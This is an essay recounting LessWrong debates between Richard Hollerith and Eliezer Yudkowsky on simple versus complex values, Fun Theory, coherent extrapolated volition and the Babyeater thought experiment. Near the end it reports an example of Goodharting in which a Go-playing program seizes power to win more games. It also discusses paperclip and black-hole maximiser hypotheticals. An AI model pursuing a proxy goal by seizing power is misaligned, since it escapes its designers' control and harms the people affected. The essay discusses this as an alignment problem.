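Hollerith also needs a reason besides simplicity to choose his values, because the simplest possible system of values gives every outcome the same value. An agent that held that system would be like Yudkowsky's rock, with no reason to do anything. Hollerith's claim that no evidence bears on values is also hard to reconcile with his hope that the right goal would follow from correct knowledge of reality.

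Two readers answered Hollerith's question about evidence. Robert Miles agreed that almost certainly nothing counts for or against a normative belief in isolation, but said that we can test such beliefs against each other and must give up at least one if two conflict. The commenter savageorange suggested that the history of dictatorships is evidence about political ideals, because most people would dislike the results. But that is evidence about consequences, and it persuades only someone who already has other values that those consequences violate. Miles's test is better, but it doesn't count against Hollerith in particular, because a very simple system with a single ultimate value has no other value for it to conflict with and so passes easily.

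Vladimir Slepnev, whose ethical beliefs Hollerith had asked to read, replied that the razor can only cut away values that a person holds less strongly than the razor itself. He added that most people's values are not that weak, even if Hollerith's were. Slepnev's point explains why the argument persuaded so few people, but it doesn't show that they were right to resist it.

Yudkowsky wanted simple rules for one part of ethics, dealing with quantities and probabilities. In *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, he described an experiment in which people gave far more to save one sick child than to save a group of eight, although the sum needed was the same. He blamed this on the brain's failure to multiply. But he was open to the idea that the value of a single event, such as a piece of music, was more complicated than he knew, whereas Hollerith wanted this part to be simple too.

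### "Value is Fragile"

Yudkowsky made his main case against simple values in "Value is Fragile", posted in January 2009. He argued that a future not shaped by a detailed inheritance from human morality would contain almost nothing of worth. Human values have many parts, he wrote, and losing even one could ruin the whole. One of his examples was boredom, meaning the desire not to do the same thing over and over. Most possible minds would explore only until they found a good enough option, then repeat it forever. An AI with every human value except boredom might fill the universe with copies of a single excellent experience. Yudkowsky named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value in "In Praise of Boredom", posted the same month.

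Some readers doubted that a universe without human values would be dull. One asked how a paperclip maximiser could be dull if it had to master nanotechnology, fusion and the dismantling of planets. This comes close to Hollerith's view, since an agent with goal system zero would value those achievements. But the paperclip maximiser would stop inventing things once further inventions no longer produced more paperclips, whereas Hollerith's agent would keep inventing.

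Another reader compared human values to the 8,000 parts of the function that the chess computer Deep Blue used to judge positions. Someone who lost all 8,000 but knew the aim was to win at chess could build a replacement. On this view, complex human values are only a means to some simpler purpose. A third reader answered that if Deep Blue had loved those 8,000 parts for their own sake, it would not have cared what its programmers wanted. The reply is good because evolution's purposes have no more authority over people than the programmers' purposes would have had over such a machine.

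Robin Hanson asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky replied that people who call the outcome fortunate are judging it by the human values it produced. This reply is consistent with his metaethics, but it limits the force of the fragility argument against Hollerith. The argument is a strong warning to anyone who shares most human values and hopes to write them down in a few lines, but Hollerith wanted to replace those values and would not count their loss as a loss of everything.

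### Galaxies devoted to fun

The disagreement became sharpest over *Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky's name for the study of how to design a future people would enjoy. In *Complex Novelty*, he discussed Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has altered his own mind to be fascinated by carving table legs and has made 162,329 of them. Yudkowsky found this horrifying because Peer learns nothing new from the latest leg.

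Yudkowsky then asked whether intelligent beings would run out of better things to do. Learning uses up fun, because nobody can have the same insight twice, but a larger mind can also take on problems that a smaller one can't understand. The number of problems a mind can represent grows roughly as 2ᴺ with its size N. Even if the number worth solving grew only as N², he expected it to far exceed the number anyone could solve before moving on to a larger mind.

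Hollerith questioned why fun should matter so much, without disputing how much of it there could be. A reader called ShardPhoenix had asked how fun differs from wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres, if it changes nothing in the outside world, and whether someone who never got bored would need fun at all. Yudkowsky answered that anyone who keeps looking for something external to affect will eventually reach the borders of reality, and that life will be empty for people who can't take joy in the merely internal. Hollerith told ShardPhoenix to keep questioning, because Yudkowsky had not answered the point about boredom. He wrote that people today have to manage their moods, just as they have to earn an income and avoid being defrauded. He asked why, once people could redesign their own minds, fun should deserve a whole series of posts when protection from fraud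 did not.

Yudkowsky's reply to ShardPhoenix did not address that point, but his posts contain an answer. He regarded boredom as part of what makes a future worth having, so removing it would be a loss even if nobody minded afterwards. Another reader, Julian Morrison, observed that any argument of the form "but then I wouldn't care" would also justify shooting oneself in the head. Hollerith agreed that a wirehead with no further effect on the world was no better off than a suicide. He objected to both wireheading and fun because he considered them useless.

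Ben Jones then asked whether Hollerith would really remove his own capacity for boredom if he could. Hollerith said he would. He also valued friendship, love and justice only as means, and he knew that saying so would put off prospective friends. He suspected that people profess many ultimate values partly because it makes them look trustworthy. Someone who won't eat a chicken on moral grounds seems unlikely to exploit a friend, and carmakers advertise as though reliable cars were sacred to them. This may well explain some of what people say about their values, but it doesn't show that someone who loves a friend for the friend's own sake is making a mistake.

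Writing as Richard_Hollerith2, Hollerith said the line about a billion galaxies was probably the one he objected to most in Yudkowsky's recent posts. He asked whether Yudkowsky, on learning that CEV did not include a desire for fun, would reject CEV or resign himself to a future with far less fun than was possible. No reply from Yudkowsky has turned up. The rules in the 2004 paper would not let Yudkowsky write fun into the AI, and at most someone with the off switch might refuse the outcome. His metaethics would also let him conclude that he had been wrong about fun, but he would have to decide whether the mistake was his or the extrapolation's, with no independent way to check.

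Hollerith also said that he had never seen a satisfactory definition of fun that applied to minds very different from those of mammals. A reader of *High Challenge*, another of the fun posts, made the point by imagining that lizards had planned the future. They might have based it on a theory of basking on hot rocks, and the reader suggested that there may be experiences as far beyond fun as fun is beyond basking. This argument is a better objection to a fixed plan for fun than to CEV, which is meant to let people's values change as they learn more. It also doesn't support Hollerith's position, because the reader was looking for better experiences and Hollerith thought that no experience had value in itself.

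### Nonhuman minds and the knowledge of morality

Hollerith also asked Yudkowsky whether, if humanity died out and left no legacy, any nonhuman intelligence that arose later would be unable to learn about morality. He anticipated the reply that a sentient one might be able to, and asked what "sentient" meant and why a paperclip maximiser would not qualify. The surviving comments include no answer either, but Yudkowsky's metaethics implies one.

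On Yudkowsky's account, the calculation behind the word "right" has the same results whether or not anyone is left to carry it out, so torture would still be wrong after human extinction. A later mind might happen to study that calculation, but without traces of human minds it would have no reason to single it out. Similarly, an alien species could invent chess after every human board and rule book had gone, without knowing that humans had played it. If traces of human minds did survive, a sufficiently intelligent mind could learn what was right and still not care, as a paperclip maximiser would not.

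Sentience makes less difference than Hollerith expected. Yudkowsky's Pebblesorters could be fully conscious without being moved by anything that is right. A history similar to humanity's would help. Yudkowsky wrote in *In Praise of Boredom* that humans might want to befriend an alien species that had independently evolved sympathy, boredom and consciousness. Such aliens could work out part of human morality by examining themselves, though they might miss the rest.

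Hollerith's question is awkward for Yudkowsky because people usually suppose that any sufficiently thoughtful being can discover moral truths. Hollerith hoped for a goal that follows from rationality and knowledge of reality, which would fit that assumption because a nonhuman mind could reason its way to the same goal. But he had not found the goal or shown how anyone could derive it, and he had denied that evidence could help.

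## The black hole question of 2009 and how the argument ended

Early in 2009, Hollerith found a question on which his values and Yudkowsky's led to opposite answers. It came up in the comments on the first part of *Three Worlds Collide*, Yudkowsky's eight-part science-fiction story. Yudkowsky (2009) posted that part, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, on 30 January. The exchange took place no earlier than 31 January, because in it Yudkowsky refers to the second part, which he posted that day.

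### From paperclips to black holes

A human starship meets the Babyeaters, crystalline aliens who may each have a hundred children and eat nearly all of them, although the children can talk, protest and scream. The Babyeaters could have altered themselves to have one child each, but they regard the killing as the central truth of life, and their word for "good" means "to eat children".

Yudkowsky did not intend the Babyeaters as villains. They have honour, friendship and science, and they have ended war among themselves. He told readers that a battle between good and good can hold an audience better than one between good and evil, and that the Babyeaters posed a hard question because they were not orcs.

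The commenter Carl Shulman doubted that such a species would evolve. He argued that a tribe that put its effort into growing food would defeat tribes that wasted effort on children they were going to eat. Yudkowsky admitted that he had chosen the aliens first and made up their evolutionary history afterwards. Shulman thought that many evolved species were probably at least as abhorrent, but he would still rather have a world of Babyeaters than one of paperclips. Yudkowsky asked whether he could still say so after reading, in the second part, how the children die slowly in their parents' stomachs. Yudkowsky himself would take the paperclips, as long as the machine making them ran no sentient simulations, meaning models of minds that could suffer.

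Hollerith, posting as Richard_Hollerith2, then made the alternative bleaker. A vast region of paperclips might evolve into something interesting after billions of years, so he first supposed that the paperclip maximiser stayed to guard them. Next he replaced it with a superintelligence whose only aim is to turn everything within its reach into supermassive black holes, from which nothing interesting could come unless our understanding of physics is fundamentally wrong. He asked whether Yudkowsky would prefer even this to the Babyeaters, and Yudkowsky said he would take the black holes, "of course".

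Hollerith had expected the answer, but it still shocked him. He called the black holes the most evil end he had been able to imagine. Dropping matter into a black hole can release a great deal of usable energy, and he could imagine purposes that would justify doing so. But he was horrified by the idea of doing it for its own sake, with black holes so massive that nothing would ever come back out.

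### The choice under each set of values

Yudkowsky gave no calculation, but his earlier posts suggest one. The black holes contain nobody, so for him they hold neither value nor suffering, and their total is zero. In the Babyeater world, 99 children die for each one that grows up. Let g be the value of a survivor's life, and let s be the harm in the short life and painful death of a child who is eaten. For each survivor, the Babyeater world is then worth

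g − 99s.

If g is 50 and s is 1, the result is −49, and the black holes are better. Yudkowsky's choice requires only that one such death be more than 1/99 as bad as an adult life is good. Someone who thought the adults' lives extremely good could use the same calculation and reach the opposite answer, since raising g to 200 gives +101. One reader in the thread remarked that the choice depends on the parameter values.

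Hollerith gave experiences no value in themselves, so for him g and s are both zero. The Babyeaters' world is then worth p × V, where p is the probability that they will eventually have some good and lasting effect on reality and V is the value of that effect. The black holes are worth nothing, so he has to prefer the Babyeaters whenever p is above zero, no matter how many children they eat. In another comment on the story, he wrote that eating the children had been a valid means at an early stage of their technology, when the only alternative was severe and chronic overpopulation.

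Hollerith said the loss of potential horrified him. Once spacetime consists of supermassive black holes, it stays that way until the end of time, a state he called maximum entropy, citing the physicist Roger Penrose. He compared suffering, which passes, to a bad cold or flu that is gone one morning and leaves the future as bright as it would have been anyway. The comparison may suit a civilisation, which can recover from a bad period, but it doesn't suit a child who is eaten and so can't recover.

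The example is also a problem for Hollerith's claim that only permanent effects matter. A universe of black holes is about as permanent an effect as anyone could produce, so permanence can't be what makes an effect good. Objecting that the black holes destroy potential isn't enough, because potential is normally worth having for what people can do with it. Goal system zero provides a more direct objection. Matter inside a black hole can't secure its own energy supply, improve its intelligence or study physics, which are the system's ends.

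Hollerith's reason for his preference was unusual, but a commenter called Unknown would also have chosen the Babyeaters over the black holes or the paperclips, and would even rather have been a Babyeater. Unknown took this as strong evidence that human morality is less unified than Yudkowsky believed, and predicted that the results of CEV would horrify him.

Another reader put a harder case to Yudkowsky, in which he and the Babyeaters' captain both prefer a universe of paperclips to one containing both humans and Babyeaters, and each knows the other's view. The reader asked whether Yudkowsky would then press a button that exterminated humanity. The thread contains no answer from him. But he had compared the paperclips only with a world of Babyeaters, and a flourishing human civilisation might be good enough to outweigh what the Babyeaters do. Even if it were not, killing the humans would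 remove the part of the universe he valued most and leave the Babyeaters' children to be eaten.

### Would Hollerith change his mind on reflection?

Yudkowsky answered Hollerith's horror with a joke: "you are now officially as weird as a Yudkowskian alien". He added that if he ever wrote about such a species, he would name it after Hollerith. The archived thread omits commenters' names, but the writer of this comment also defends the Babyeaters to Shulman as his own fiction, so he must be Yudkowsky.

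A reply from an account that Anna Salamon shared with Steve Rayhawk quoted the joke and turned to what it implied for CEV. Both Yudkowsky and Hollerith addressed their answers to "Anna", so Salamon was probably the writer. Programmers could make CEV's phrase "knew more, thought faster" precise in many ways. Salamon asked Yudkowsky which of these possibilities he considered likely:

1. Hollerith would change his stated preferences under every reasonable meaning of the phrase.
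2. Under at least one reasonable method of extrapolation, all normal humans would come to agree with a goal close to Hollerith's.
3. Two fairly normal humans, each extrapolated by some reasonable method, could end up as far apart as Hollerith and Yudkowsky appeared to be.

Yudkowsky replied that "every reasonable meaning" was a very strong condition. He put the probability at 95 per cent that a substantial fraction of the reasonable meanings would "deconvert" Hollerith, and at perhaps 80 per cent that most of them would. He thought there was a negligible chance that everyone would adopt Hollerith's goal. He assigned the remaining probability to radical disagreement. If Hollerith's position was consistent at all, he said, Hollerith had reached it by adopting an unusual sequence of moral beliefs and could easily have reached a different one.

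Yudkowsky did not say how much extrapolated people would disagree, but it could be a great deal. If even one reasonable method leaves Hollerith's values intact, and no method leads everyone else to adopt them, some extrapolated people will disagree with him. Salamon's wording also allowed two people to be extrapolated by different methods, so part of the disagreement might come from the methods rather than the people. Yudkowsky's estimate of 80 per cent left a 20 per cent chance that at least half of the reasonable methods would fail to deconvert Hollerith.

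These answers support Hollerith's complaint from a year earlier that whoever programmed CEV would have to settle many ambiguities. If some reasonable methods preserve his values and others remove them, the programmers help to decide what he "really" wants when they choose a method. Marcello had raised a related worry in 2008, that a person's mood on hearing an argument might affect whether they came to trust it. Yudkowsky had replied that a Friendly AI should act where people's wishes cohere and not where they don't. That is sensible, but the programmers still need a method for finding where the wishes cohere.

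### Salamon's 10 per cent

Salamon was less ready than Yudkowsky to dismiss the idea that people might converge on something like Hollerith's goal. She thought Hollerith and Roko both seemed to be looking, at least in part, for a non-arbitrary goal. Assuming a well-defined goal of this kind exists, she gave perhaps a 10 per cent probability that some reasonable method of extrapolation would lead 95 per cent of humans to it. She expected only a minority of reasonable methods to do so, and acknowledged that this was a different claim from the one she had first put to Yudkowsky.

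Her reason was that a truly non-arbitrary goal should be reachable by more than one route. Hollerith had reached his by an unlikely path, but other people might reach the same goal in other ways. She described three choices that would make this more likely. An extrapolation method could give extra weight to people's less arbitrary preferences, such as whatever leads them to appreciate the game of Go or the integers. It could favour changes that make a person's values more coherent, including changes driven by a dislike of lost purposes. Or it could count earlier physical processes, such as biological evolution and even gamma rays, as part of the "person" it was extrapolating.

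The 10 per cent is the chance that, if a suitable goal exists, some reasonable method leads nearly everyone to it. The chance that a method picked at random does so is lower. If the goal has a 50 per cent chance of existing, and one reasonable method in five works when any does, that lower chance is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01, or 1 per cent. The methods that Salamon described also build in a preference for the non-arbitrary, so agreement among the extrapolated people would partly reflect that choice. She asked Yudkowsky whether he disagreed, but no answer from him appears in the thread.

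A reader called steven asked whether a preference against arbitrariness could be stable, since the preference itself seems rather arbitrary. Hollerith preferred to say that he was minimising algorithmic complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that could specify a goal. He thought this was no less stable than Occam's razor, on which he had based his argument for simple values. That answers the question about stability, but the black hole example counts against the criterion. "Put all matter into black holes" is a very short goal, probably shorter than goal system zero, yet Hollerith considered it the most evil goal imaginable, so he must have been relying on something besides simplicity to tell them apart.

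### The dispute over made-up numbers

Hollerith thought it absurd to pull figures such as 80 and 95 per cent out of the air. Salamon answered that everyone has to act under uncertainty, and that stating numbers makes mistakes easier to find. For example, others can notice when someone's probabilities for incompatible outcomes add up to more than one.

Hollerith replied that it takes very little effort to "rattle off" a probability, and that doing so gives most readers a false impression of careful thought. He had concluded from Judea Pearl's book *Causality* that a probability is nearly useless unless its author shows how he or she arrived at it. He wanted Yudkowsky to name the factors that would lead a person to adopt goal system zero or give it up. Until then, he would assume that Yudkowsky hadn't thought enough about the question and was "just blowing me off". He also said Yudkowsky had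 shown signs of not understanding the system well enough to estimate anything about it, and offered to describe those signs if anyone asked.

Hollerith had a point about the 95 and 80 per cent, because Yudkowsky gave no reasons for them. But Yudkowsky did explain why he thought universal agreement with Hollerith so unlikely, and Salamon gave reasons for her 10 per cent. Her defence of numbers also works for Yudkowsky's two figures, because anyone can check that the more demanding claim has the lower probability. Hollerith also made rough estimates without showing his working, including one a few months later of how long our spacetime can support life.

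In the same thread, Hollerith reported that Roko had had "a conversion experience" and now praised both CEV and Yudkowsky's posts on fun. Salamon had grouped Roko with Hollerith a little earlier, so Roko was an example of someone with hopes similar to Hollerith's who changed his mind after more thought. But his change of mind is weak evidence about Hollerith, because the two men had different reasons for their views.

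### Hollerith's own version of CEV

By May 2009 Hollerith had stopped trying to win people over, but he was still thinking about how CEV might work. He could also be fair to CEV. He told a commenter named denis bider that the plan did not require anyone to define or list their terminal values before launch, and he once asked a moderator to delete one of his comments because it was not charitable enough to CEV's supporters.

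In his 2009 exchanges on LessWrong, Hollerith suggested getting away from the "slippery concept of preference or volition". The superintelligence would instead predict what would have happened if it had never existed, and then bring that about with certain corrections. For example, if Joe suffered brain damage the day before the superintelligence existed, it would arrange things as Joe would have arranged them without the injury, perhaps after learning about him from his internet posts. Hollerith pointed out that morality would still have a large influence, since any competent predictor would see that people's sense of right and wrong has huge effects on what happens.

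The proposal may have appealed to Hollerith because it measures people by their effects. He had objected that Yudkowsky's superintelligence would stop him from pursuing his own goal. Under Hollerith's proposal, whatever he would have achieved without the machine would become part of its plan, whether or not other people shared his values.

But the proposal depends heavily on the corrections. A world without the superintelligence might contain a nuclear war, or a different and worse AI built a year later, and nobody would want a machine to reproduce either. Nearly everyone would agree that the machine should undo Joe's brain damage, but it is less clear whether it should also undo his ignorance, his bad temper or his indifference to strangers. Its builders would need a standard for what counts as damage. The obvious standard is what Joe would want if he understood himself better, which brings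 back the idea of volition that Hollerith was trying to avoid.

### Later statements

During the same exchanges, Hollerith described his commitment to goal system zero as strong and deep, like Garcia's. In another comment he wrote of "my period of loyalty to goal system zero" and of a "former version of me". The surviving copy of that comment is undated, but he presumably wrote it after May 2009. He was responding to a commenter he called Z.M., who thought that people should always do the best thing they can. Hollerith added that the best thing is often to stop planning and rest. He did not say why he had given up the system or what had replaced it, and he did not credit Yudkowsky with the change.

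Other readers of LessWrong kept arguing about CEV. In a discussion from about 2024, one critic collected many objections to it, including that there is no single correct way to make a person more intelligent and that different experiences would leave the same person with different values. A defender accepted that CEV might not have one best answer, but thought a random choice among the many futures people would love would still be very good. No statement by Yudkowsky on CEV from 2025 or 2026 has turned up.

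Hollerith's latest known comment on the subject, posted as rhollerith, is also undated. It probably belongs to an exchange with Gordon Seidoh Worley about AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and so dates from that year or later. They were discussing Goodharting, which happens when a system pursues a measurable stand-in for its designers' goal so hard that it fails to achieve the goal itself. Worley's example was a program that seizes power to win more games of Go, because its designers measured winning and forgot to penalise side effects. Hollerith recalled Worley, if he was the person addressed, arguing that this problem made CEV unworkable. Hollerith disagreed. He thought humans could probably achieve CEV with enough time, money and talent, and protection from meddling.

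This is more favorable to CEV than anything he is known to have written in 2008, when he feared that it would devote the future to happiness. But his complaint then was mainly about what CEV would do if it worked. Hollerith could believe that CEV was achievable and still not want anyone to carry it out, and the surviving part of the comment does not show whether he had come to want it.
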